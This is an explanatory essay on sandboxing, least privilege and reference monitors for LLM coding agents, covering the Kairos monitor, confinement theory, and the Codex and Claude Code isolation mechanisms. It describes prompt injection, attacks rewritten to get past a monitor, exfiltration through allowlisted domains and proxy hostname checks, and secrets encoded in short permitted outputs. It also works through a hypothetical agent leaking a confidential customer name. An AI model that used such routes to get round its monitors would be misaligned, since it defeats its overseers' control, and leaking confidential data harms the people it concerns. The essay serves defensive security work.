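# Least privilege and OS-level isolation for LLM agent subprocesses: what these controls constrain and what they leave open

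## Agents, subprocesses and the three controls

An LLM agent is a large language model that other software runs in a loop, turning the model's output into actions on a computer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user stating a task in ordinary language and the model completing it by repeatedly calling tools such as web browsers, compilers and email search. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the model's output, runs the tools and starts other programs. A subprocess is any program that the harness or another subprocess starts. An effect is anything that changes or becomes known outside the model as a result of the agent's actions, such as a new line in a file, a request to a server or a message on a public page.

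By default, a subprocess has the same access as the person who launched the harness. Least privilege is the long-standing security rule that a program should get only the access its task needs. Developers apply it to agents by isolating the process, starting it without the secrets of the user's session, and restricting the tools the model may call. These three controls govern access, but an agent can also do harm with access it is supposed to have, for instance by posting a message it shouldn't have. It is much harder to say what access rules can do about that kind of harm.

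### From model output to effect

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a company's code repository and then post a status comment on one public issue, a web page where users and developers follow a single bug. The agent would sensibly start by running the test and looking at the failure.

The harness begins by assembling a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a developer's own machine. The prompt includes the user's request and a definition of each tool, which gives its name, description and parameters. The shell tool's parameters include the command, a working directory and a time limit. The model can then respond with ordinary text or request a tool call, in this case by giving the name of the shell tool and the command that runs the tests. That request is still only text, and "the model never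 runs anything" (Florida Atlantic University, *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*).

Next the harness parses the output. The programmer Simon Willison describes a minimal version in which the model is prompted to wrap a function call in a tag, and the harness finds the tag, probably with a simple text pattern, and executes its contents. Codex instead receives a structured record with the tool's name and arguments in separate fields. In both versions the harness has the whole request before it executes anything, so this is the natural place for a check. *How the agent loop works*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, describes hooks that let a developer intercept, change or block a call at this point.

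The call then runs by one of two routes. A shell command runs as a subprocess. The harness starts a shell, which starts the test runner, which loads the company's code and all the libraries that code depends on. Posting the comment would more likely go through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Sandboxing the test run therefore does not necessarily restrict the tool that posts the comment.

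The harness then appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic describes a similar session. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then tells the user that it has fixed the bug, after all the changes to the machine have been made. According to Bolin, a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a user who reads the closing message is reading the model's summary of their effects.

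### What a subprocess inherits

On Unix-like systems a program usually starts another by making a copy of itself, which then calls one of the "exec" functions to replace its own code with the new program's. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *exec(3p)* page, which gives the standard for these functions, specifies what survives the replacement, and the answer is nearly everything that bears on access. Network access is missing from its list of inherited attributes, but on an ordinary machine any process can open outgoing connections unless someone has set a limit. For the test run, the defaults come to this:

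| What passes on | What the test run gets from it |
|---|---|
| User and group identity | The right to read, change or delete whatever files the developer can |
| Environment variables | Every setting in the harness's environment, including any passwords or access keys |
| Working directory | A starting point for file names, with no barrier around it |
| Open files | Continued use of any file or connection the harness had open and did not mark for closing |
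| Network | Connections to any address the machine can reach |

Environment variables are named pieces of text that each process carries, such as the list of directories in which to look for programs. Developers also keep access keys in them, since almost any program can read them from there. Anthropic documents that a variable set in a terminal before launching Claude Code reaches the harness. The ordinary exec functions pass the caller's environment on to the next program, while other versions take a fresh list instead. A harness can therefore be written to withhold its variables from the programs it starts, but some set-ups keep the default and pass them on. Security Boulevard's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code* (2026) warned that Amazon cloud keys which a user configures so that Claude Code can reach its model may also go to every shell command, MCP server and subprocess it starts. Depending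 on what those keys permit, a test runner could gain broad access to a company's cloud account.

Computer scientists call this kind of access ambient authority. A program has it because of who runs the program, not because someone granted it for the task, and can use it just by naming a resource. For example, if a library inside the test run tries to open the developer's private login key by its path, the operating system compares the process's user identity with the file's permissions and opens the file if they match. This check doesn't consider whether fixing the failing test requires the key. The alternative is to give a program a reference to a particular file that carries the permission with it, so that the program can use only what it was given.

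People have tolerated ambient authority for decades. For ordinary software this was partly justified, because the user picked the program, its developers had fixed in advance what it would do, and an expert could inspect the code to see whether it needed the access it had. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this justification doesn't hold for agents. An agent in effect composes many small programs as it runs, so there is no fixed program to inspect, and the only statement of purpose is a sentence or two from the user.

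### Least privilege, and the job it refers to

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard definition of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, without anyone having to foresee what the error will be. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused, since fewer programs held it. They compared the principle to the military's need-to-know rule.

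The same paper defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which it can therefore hold accountable. When an agent runs under the developer's own login, the computer has one principal where there should be two. File permissions alone then cannot give the agent less access than the developer has, so another control must separate the two.

What least privilege should allow depends on the job, and an agent's job is new each time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 of a project on GitLab, a code-hosting site. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would deny it everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. No one could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for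 a summary of the issue, the policy has to change while the agent's memory already holds text written by strangers. They observe that starting over is secure but discards the work done so far. One might add that even a policy this tight leaves the wording of the comment to the model.

### Three controls

Process isolation puts the subprocess in a sandbox, a set of limits on files, network and system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). The limits are enforced by the operating system or by a hypervisor, which runs several virtual computers on one machine. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents this as setting boundaries in advance so that the agent can work inside them without asking permission for each command. The network limit is usually an egress allowlist, which names the destinations that the process may contact. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic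 Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the NVIDIA red team that probes systems for weaknesses, explains that a harness can examine a command before it runs but cannot monitor it once a subprocess takes over. The main advantage of isolation is that limits in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

A clean environment keeps a subprocess from inheriting secrets, such as keys, from the user's session. The harness builds a new set of environment variables for each subprocess and includes only what the work requires. When a task needs a secret, a credential broker outside the sandbox can attach it to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without holding the key. NVIDIA recommends this kind of arrangement. A clean environment is still useful inside a sandbox, because a process under the strictest file limits can still read its own environment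 variables.

Tool permissions apply earlier, after the harness has parsed a call but before it runs the call. A rule allows the call, refuses it, or asks a person to decide. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command that matches no rule in Claude Code's manual mode needs approval by default. If a call is refused, the session continues and the harness returns the refusal to the model as the call's result. The model typically then tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Tool permissions are the only one of the three controls that acts on a tool's name and arguments, whereas a sandbox acts on files and connections.

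### Four causes of harm

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them. It works because the user's request, the files and the tool results all reach the model as text in one prompt. NVIDIA treats this as the primary threat to coding agents and lists places where planted instructions may appear, including repositories, pull requests (proposals to change code), change history, agent instruction files and replies from MCP servers. Forbidding an agent to follow any instructions it finds in such content would severely limit what it can do. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that tool documentation is meant to change an agent's behaviour, and that an agent asked to summarise one issue may rightly decide to read another issue that the first depends on. These cases differ from an attack in where the instruction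 came from and how far it shifts the task, but an agent often cannot establish the source.

The model may also misjudge when no adversary is involved. It can produce different outputs from the same prompt, and training it never to do a certain thing gives a guarantee that Christodorescu and colleagues call "conditional and statistical". Users also leave a lot unsaid in their requests. Someone who asks for a status comment, for example, seldom lists what to leave out of it.

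Users also add risk. A careless user may launch the harness from a terminal with keys in its environment, or approve a request without reading it after approving many others. NVIDIA warns of this habituation wherever safety depends on manual approval. A malicious user can ask the agent to do something harmful. Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified the possibility that an intruder is an otherwise legitimate user as the biggest complication in shared computer systems.

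The remaining cause is faulty third-party code, which can do damage even when the user and the model both act properly. A test run executes libraries written by strangers, and an MCP server may come from anyone. A bug or hidden malicious routine in any of them runs with whatever access the subprocess inherited. This is the oldest of the four problems. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary covers it under "confinement", defined as letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that the program cannot release the data.

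Isolation and a clean environment constrain a subprocess regardless of what caused its behavior. A sandbox that forbids writing outside the repository stops the write whether a planted instruction, a poor guess, a reckless user or a broken library caused it, provided that the user cannot switch the sandbox off. Tool permissions are also independent of the cause when a fixed rule decides, but less so when a person decides, because that person may be the reckless user.

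### The issue comment

With all three controls in place, subprocesses of the agent from the opening example may write only inside the repository, and their environment holds no cloud keys. The egress allowlist contains only the issue tracker, and the agent may call only one tool that acts on an outside service, which posts a comment on the issue in question. The harness runs outside the sandbox and still exchanges text with the company that hosts the model. This configuration is careful by the standards of current practice, and each permission serves some part of the task.

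The agent fixes the bug, and the test passes. The test exists because one customer's data made the program crash, and a note in the test file names that customer. The company has promised the customer to keep their business relationship confidential. The agent had to read the file to do its work. It then posts an accurate comment on the public issue, saying that the crash is fixed and naming the customer whose data caused it.

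The model misjudged, partly because the user did not think to mention the promise. Nobody had planted an instruction and no library had misbehaved, but a planted line in the issue could have produced the same comment through the same tool. The comment would be inappropriate either way, because an appropriate message is one whose content, recipient and purpose fit what the user wants and what the people concerned may expect. Saltzer and Schroeder define protection as the mechanisms that control which programs can access stored information, and by that definition the agent's access to the test file and the comment tool was in order. Privacy, which they define separately, is the ability of a person or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom information about them is released. The customer had made that decision, but no setting in the configuration recorded it.

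## What theory says a monitor can enforce

The settings in that example had no bearing on the customer's name, but they would have stopped many other actions. For instance, if a library in the test run had tried to send the test file to the library author's server, the egress allowlist would have blocked the connection. Security theory explains why such a rule holds whatever prompted the connection, and what rules of this kind cannot enforce.

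### The conditional guarantee

Let X be an unwanted effect, such as a connection to any address other than the issue tracker. If every effect must pass a check, the agent cannot alter or disable that check, and the check refuses X, then X does not happen. To see why, suppose X did happen. It must have passed the check, which the agent could not have changed. But the check refuses X, so this is a contradiction. The proof does not depend on the model, its training or the text in its prompt, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

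These conditions go back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it, and had to assume one of them might be hostile. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be analyzed and tested completely.

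The mechanism must be small enough to examine, because otherwise nobody could establish that the other conditions hold. The proof above doesn't use this requirement. The check must also run every time. Anderson argued that if some programs are exempt from it, they become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the shell tool, so this applies to every MCP server.

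Anderson's example of a failure was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The supervisor itself could not serve as a reliable monitor, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several attempts to break into it had succeeded.

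### A monitor around a whole agent

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. Its effects can leave the microVM through only three channels: the project's working directory, the network, and the terminal where the user gives tasks and reads answers. The monitor runs on the host machine, outside the agent's reach. It observes file operations and network requests, whereas a check inside the harness would observe only the tool call. A file that a tool writes and a file that the agent's own script writes therefore look the same to the monitor.

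Kairos has three guarantees. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and an effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. Hempel and colleagues state these guarantees for a fully adversarial agent, assuming that the monitored channels are the only ones, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the company hosting the model does not collude with the attacker. The last assumption is necessary because the agent has to exchange text with that company, and Kairos logs this traffic but does not block it. The guarantees do not cover escapes from the virtual machine, hidden channels, denial of service, or any harm that the agent's reply to the user causes by itself.

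The promise about irreversible effects goes beyond Anderson's design, in which the monitor must decide immediately. Kairos can also hold an effect, which helps when a step looks harmless until its consequences appear. It writes a file change to a copy that only the agent sees, or holds a request at the boundary while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. A written policy settles most effects, and Kairos defers the rest to what the paper calls an oracle, which was a language model in the experiments but could be a person. The oracle can release only effects that the policy deferred, so it can never overrule a refusal.

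All this guarantees that the monitor controls each effect, but not that it releases the right ones. Hempel and colleagues call the second problem authorization, and for it they offer measurements instead of a guarantee. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated user tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. With an agent built on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with Kairos. When no attack was present, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. They ran each configuration once, so small differences mean little.

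When the monitor instead refused everything that the policy could not approve by itself, attack success barely changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. On this benchmark, the fixed rules therefore provided the security, but the system needed the fallible judge to be usable. The judge was also a weak point. In a harder test, where a second model rewrote the planted instructions to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document.

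### What a legitimate output can carry

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the system blocks all unauthorized access, the program can still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but the customer can at least see the wrong results, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

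A program that never calls another program cannot leak information, but hardly any useful program meets that rule, since even reading a file involves the operating system. Lampson therefore listed the ways a program can still leak. Some use storage, such as a file that the program's owner can read later, and an operating system can block these fairly easily once someone has found them all. Others are covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed.

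That leaves the outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is a bill. The system can't block it because the owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode private data in the amounts. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate it, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what goes into the channel. For example, if a vendor publishes its prices, the customer can compute the bill. For the issue comment, the developer would write the text or let the agent choose among a few fixed sentences. That might be practical for status comments, but the agent could no longer write its own text.

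An easier option, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to limit how much a channel can carry. The obvious limit on a comment is its length, but even a short comment can carry a secret. An alphabet of 64 symbols (capital and small letters, digits and two punctuation marks) carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits per character, so a 256-bit encryption key fits in 43 characters (256 ÷ 6 ≈ 42.7). A 40-character limit would keep the whole key out of one comment, but the key could be split across two. If the company has 1,000 customers, identifying one of them takes about 10 bits, or two characters.

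Length limits work better against bulk leaks. Ten megabytes of customer records are 80 million bits, which would take some 13 million characters to send. At 280 characters per comment, that is nearly 48,000 comments, so a cap on the number of posts would stop the leak almost at once. A developer can reasonably use such limits to protect a database, but they do very little to protect a password, a key or a name.

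### Confused deputies, permission and authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the company had given it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

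The operating system had applied its rule correctly. Hardy went through the obvious repairs and found none that worked. The compiler couldn't refuse output files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It couldn't refuse names in SYSX, because that directory didn't exist when the compiler was written and some people had legitimate access to it. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one the operating system should apply.

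Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that carries its own permission. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having one. An agent that posts with the developer's login while following a stranger's text has the same problem as the compiler, and a credential broker may have it too. A capability for one comment box would at least limit the agent to posting there, but it would not have protected the customer's name, because the task required both the test file and the comment box.

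The case for capabilities also depends on what least privilege is supposed to minimize. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly to an object, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends copies to Bob, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. In an example Karp (2026) gave on a mailing list about capabilities, you have permission to call a service that updates a database when you call it, so you have authority to make that update.

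Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. The command "cat" can do the same job with two files that the shell has already opened, so it needs no other access. As long as programs receive names, the least authority that lets them work is nearly all of the user's authority.

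In the issue example, the test run has no permission to post anything, but the harness appends its output to the prompt from which the model writes the comment. The test run therefore has some authority over a public web page, even though its sandbox blocks every connection. A diagram of permissions can reliably rule out such authority if it shows no path, but if a path exists, the authority depends on how the programs along it behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions that separate bounds based on paths from bounds that depend on behavior. One of the programs along the path in this example is a language model, so any bound that relies on its behavior will be loose.

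### What one run can show

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information only about the current run up to the present moment, not about what the program will do next or what it would have done with other inputs. Firewalls, operating system kernels and reference monitors are all monitors of this kind.

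Schneider treats a policy as a condition on the whole set S of runs that a program can produce. A monitor of this sort judges each run σ by itself, so the policy must take the form "for every σ in S, p(σ)", where p is a test on single runs. If p rejects an unfinished run, it must also reject every continuation, because the program might stop before any later step could correct the problem. And if p rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which say that some definite bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property, since the bad thing is a forbidden operation, but a guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource is not, because however long someone has waited, access may still come.

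Information flow fails at an earlier point because it isn't a condition on single runs. Suppose the agent does the same job twice, with test files that differ only in the customer's name. If the two comments differ as a result, information about the customer has reached the public, and if they are identical, none has done so through their text. Looking at one comment alone can't always settle which is the case. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named policies of this type. It defines a trace property as a set of runs and a hyperproperty as a set of trace properties. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for checking and monitoring hyperproperties, so the obstacle applies to monitors that see a single run, not to every possible method.

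A monitor can still prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter policy. Schneider gives the rule that a program may send nothing after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". This rule would have kept the customer's name off the issue page, but it would also have blocked every other comment, since the agent has to read files to fix the bug. To be effective, the rule must also define sending to include every way the program can send a message, some of which may be obscure.

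Later work changed what the monitor can do. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and works out which policies remain enforceable. Kairos is designed so that its monitor can only observe traffic between the agent and the model provider. Its deferrals, however, extend the monitor's power, since a monitor that can hold an effect and release it later can enforce strictly more policies than one that can only stop the program, though it still decides from a single run.

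Even given this result, a very simple monitor could have blocked the issue comment, because a rule that no comment may contain that customer's name is a safety property. The developer had not written the rule because nothing about the task suggested it was needed.

### Two messages that look the same to the rule

A more elementary argument does explain the comment. Let e be a message together with its circumstances, and let f(e) be everything the monitor observes about it. The monitor's rule takes f(e) and returns "allow" or "refuse". Suppose an appropriate message e₁ and an inappropriate one e₂ have f(e₁) = f(e₂). The rule then returns the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them. Making the rule random doesn't help. If it allows such messages with probability p, it wrongly allows e₂ with probability p and wrongly refuses e₁ with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always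 add up to 1.

Whether such a pair exists depends on f, so the natural response is to let the monitor observe more. For the issue comment this goes as follows:

| What the monitor observes | Two comments it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Destination of the connection | Any two comments of similar size on the issue tracker |
| Tool name and issue number | One that names the customer and one that doesn't |
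| The full text as well | The same sentence about a customer who was promised confidentiality and about one who agreed to publicity |
| The text and the company's record of promises | The same sentence where someone made the promise by phone and where nobody made one |

Once the monitor can see the text, a rule can search for the customer's name, provided that someone has put the name on a list. The rule will still miss a comment that describes the customer without naming them. To catch that comment, the monitor has to interpret the text, which in practice means using another language model. The monitor can then tell the two messages apart, but its judgment is fallible. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if such a monitor correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They also doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such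 a component.

A monitor cannot judge a message by reading more text if the deciding fact lies outside the message. "The crash came from this customer's data" may be a courtesy to one customer and a breach of contract with another. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, starts from the idea that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the setting. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor would need access to the contractual promise, so someone must have recorded it in a form that the monitor can read and connect to the message.

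Kairos shows how much depends on that record. Its policy checks where the values that steer an effect, such as the recipient, came from, and whether the data may go to that recipient. It doesn't require the body of a message to come from a trusted source, because a summary of an email legitimately contains the email's text. Suppose the operator, who writes the policy, has listed the issue tracker as a destination for public data. The developer's request named the issue, so the destination is trusted. Kairos treats a file as public unless the operator has declared it sensitive, and nobody had declared the test file sensitive. The policy would therefore release the comment without consulting the oracle.

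If the operator had declared the file sensitive, the customer's name would match a word in it and Kairos would defer the comment. It would also defer many harmless comments, since any word from the file counts as a match. The oracle would then decide from the task, the policy and the record of the agent's actions. None of these mentions the promise, although the sensitive label might well make the oracle cautious. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge two related limitations. Their monitor cannot distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one, and at the boundary it no longer has the tool names and arguments that a more precise rule could use.

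The argument shows that some error is unavoidable when a pair exists, but not how often such pairs occur. A developer can still choose which error to make. Refusing every public comment, for example, is a consistent policy, and a sensible one if comments matter little and secrets matter a lot. How often agents send permitted messages that they should not have sent is an empirical question.

### What a proof leaves to be checked

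The positive guarantee also has a gap, because it is conditional. Anderson asked for a proof that the model of the system is secure and a separate demonstration that the actual system corresponds to the model. The proof can be complete and correct even if the demonstration fails. Anderson's panel also listed assumptions behind the reference monitor, including user identification, physical protection of the machine, secure communication lines and working hardware.

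Testing can refute an assumption, but it can't fully close the gap, because a failed attack is only weak evidence that the assumption holds. The Air Force's contractors already used "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system, and the panel knew of none that had failed. The panel argued that even a failed attempt would show only that the system's security was unknown, because the outcome depends so much on who is on the team.

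Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, whose tools exist only as objects in a program's memory, so its tasks contain no real boundary for an effect to cross. An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The 2.7% therefore reflects the policy and the oracle. For the real boundary, they report only speed, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, and these measurements don't show whether anything can get around it. It remains an assumption that the monitored channels are the only ones, and Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

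## Process isolation as built and documented

Kairos is a research system. In the coding agents that developers install today, the kernel does most of the monitoring. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it carries out or refuses each system call. A process sandbox adds rules that the kernel applies to one process and any processes it starts.

### Launching a confined command on Linux

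On Linux, the Codex harness would run the failing test through a helper program. The notes in that program's source code, OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, are detailed enough to follow most of the launch in order.

First the harness copies itself (a "fork"), and the copy becomes the helper. The helper initially has all of the developer's access and must give up most of it before the test starts. The limits apply to the helper but not to the harness, which still needs the network to query the model.

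The helper then starts bubblewrap, an open-source program that places a process in new namespaces. A namespace is a private version of something that programs on a machine normally share. In its own process namespace, the test run can see only the processes in the sandbox, so it can't interfere with the developer's editor. Its network namespace has no connection to the outside. A user namespace gives an ordinary user the rights needed to set this up, but only inside the sandbox, so nobody has to enter an administrator's password.

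Bubblewrap also uses bind mounts to build the file tree for the test run. A bind mount makes an existing folder appear at a chosen place, either writable or read-only. Codex first mounts the whole disk read-only, then mounts the repository over it as writable, and finally mounts two folders inside the repository as read-only again: `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds settings for Codex. If a protected folder doesn't exist yet, Codex mounts an empty device in its place so that the command cannot create it. A policy can also make files unreadable if their names match a pattern. Codex finds and covers the matching files before the launch, so the pattern applies to the files that exist at that moment.

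Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, is another way to limit file access. It lets a process give up access to all files except those in the folders it lists, without needing administrator rights. The process still sees the normal file tree, but the kernel refuses access to anything outside those folders. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version of Codex that used Landlock to restrict file access. OpenAI has since moved to bubblewrap and kept Landlock as a fallback.

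A fallback is useful because some systems restrict user namespaces. According to *Sandboxing*, the documentation for the Zed code editor, which has a built-in agent, attackers have used these namespaces in a variety of attacks, and Ubuntu began restricting them in version 23.10. Anthropic explains how to exempt only bubblewrap from the restriction, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts it for the whole machine. Running that command makes it possible to confine the agent, but it also removes a protection against every other program.

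After setting up the file tree, the helper sets the "no new privileges" flag, which stops the test run from gaining an administrator's rights by starting a program that runs with them no matter who starts it. The helper then installs a seccomp filter, a short set of instructions that the kernel runs on every system call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, but it can't follow an argument that points to text in memory, such as a file name. It can therefore block a process from creating a network socket but can't restrict access to particular files, so bind mounts or Landlock have to do that. Codex uses the filter mainly to block network calls.

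Finally, the helper calls exec and becomes the test runner. The limits stay in force, and every program the test runner starts inherits them, which is useful here even though inheritance was a problem for secrets and open files. Neither Landlock nor seccomp has a call that removes a limit once it is in force, so a library running four processes further down is as confined as the test runner.

### macOS and Windows

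On macOS, Codex uses the built-in sandbox, Seatbelt. Codex launches each command through sandbox-exec, a program that takes a written profile of what the command may do. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, explains that Seatbelt denies whatever the profile doesn't permit, so Codex blocks network access by leaving network permissions out.

File and network rules are not quite enough on macOS, because a program can also send requests to system services that have more access than it does, which can lead to Hardy's confused deputy problem. Zed therefore permits only the services that developers' tools need and leaves out those that could start a program outside the sandbox. The notes for the sandboxing tool *ai-jail* describe sandbox-exec as a legacy interface that Apple has deprecated, so the macOS versions may eventually need a different sandboxing mechanism.

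Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the options that OpenAI rejected. AppContainer suits an app whose developers know in advance exactly what it needs, which isn't true of an agent. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the developer's own files and tools, and Home editions of Windows lack it. Labeling the workspace as low-trust would have let every low-trust process on the computer write to it.

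OpenAI instead combined several older features. Windows keeps an access list for each file, which names the security identifiers that may read or change it. An identifier normally represents a user or group, but a program can create one that represents neither. Codex creates such an identifier for its sandbox and adds it to the workspace's access list. It then runs commands with a write-restricted token, so Windows allows a write only if both the account running the command and at least one identifier on a short list in the token have permission. A write to the developer's photo folder would normally fail because no identifier on that list has permission there, even if the account does.

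Restricting network access was harder. Wiesen's first version set environment variables that sent ordinary tools to a dead address, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection, as some benign programs do. The Windows firewall can block connections reliably. It cannot identify processes by the type of token they carry, but it can identify them by user account, so Codex now creates two extra accounts, one with network access and one that the firewall blocks, and runs commands under them. This gives the agent a separate principal on the computer. The set-up requires administrator rights, and Codex has to give the new accounts permission to read folders such as the developer's profile.

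### How a proxy enforces an egress allowlist

Turning the network off is fairly simple, but allowing one destination is more complicated because policies specify hostnames while the kernel uses numeric addresses. Codex and Claude Code both use a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the processes inside it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the arrangement for Claude Code. The only way out of the sandbox is a local socket that leads to the proxy. To reach the issue tracker, a command sends the proxy the tracker's name. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. Otherwise, the proxy refuses or the user has to decide. Codex on Linux similarly combines an empty network namespace with a bridge to its proxy, and once the bridge works, the seccomp filter stops the command from opening other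 local sockets. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile permits connections only to the proxy's ports on the same machine.

Unlike in the first Windows version, a program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring it, because no other route exists. Some legitimate programs fail as a result. Zed warns that tools such as SSH, which many developers use to fetch code, may not work even when the user has approved the host.

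The proxy in Claude Code checks only the hostname supplied by the program making the request and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist, and that code can send data out through a broad entry such as github.com. An organization can use its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex checks whether an allowed hostname resolves to a private address, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk of a hostile name server redirecting the connection.

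An entry on the list may also allow more than its author intended. After data left one of its products through an approved domain, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as granting every function that someone can reach at each domain. The entry for the issue tracker lets the process read issue 745, but it also lets the process post on any other issue it has credentials for.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

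Process sandboxes are one of several ways to isolate a command. The main difference between them is how much the command shares with the host, meaning the user's actual computer or the server:

| Type | Kernel | Files and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | The user's own, with limits on access |
| Container | The host's | A separate set, plus any folder the user mounts |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a program on the host | A separate set, plus any folder the user mounts |
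| Virtual machine | Its own, on virtual hardware | A separate set, plus any folder the user mounts |

A bug in a shared kernel can let a confined program escape. In a process sandbox or an ordinary container, the program makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. With gVisor, those calls go to a substitute kernel, which handles most of them itself and makes a narrower range of calls to the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, a program that takes over the guest kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

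A virtual machine is a stronger boundary than a process sandbox, but it doesn't protect what is inside it. If the developer mounts the repository so that the agent can work on it, a command run in either one can damage the repository.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* argues that many developers have customized their laptops, and that copying that setup into a container takes work. Codex therefore runs commands in the developer's existing environment and restricts them there. Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) presents three prototypes that instead send every command from Claude Code, Codex or another agent to a separate Linux system. One uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in a confined environment, and the others use Apple's containers and the QEMU virtual machine. In all three, the command can reach only the folders and hosts that the user allows.

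Anthropic uses a different type of isolation for each of its three main agent products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that code from claude.ai, the chat service, runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. This code never touches the user's computer, so the container's main purpose is to protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers apart. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's own machine. Claude Cowork, which does general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. The virtual machine can access only a folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder.

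Anthropic isolates Claude Code and Cowork differently because their users differ. It expects a developer using Claude Code to be able to read a shell command and judge whether to allow it outside the sandbox, but doesn't expect this of an office worker using Cowork. Cowork therefore needs a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgment.

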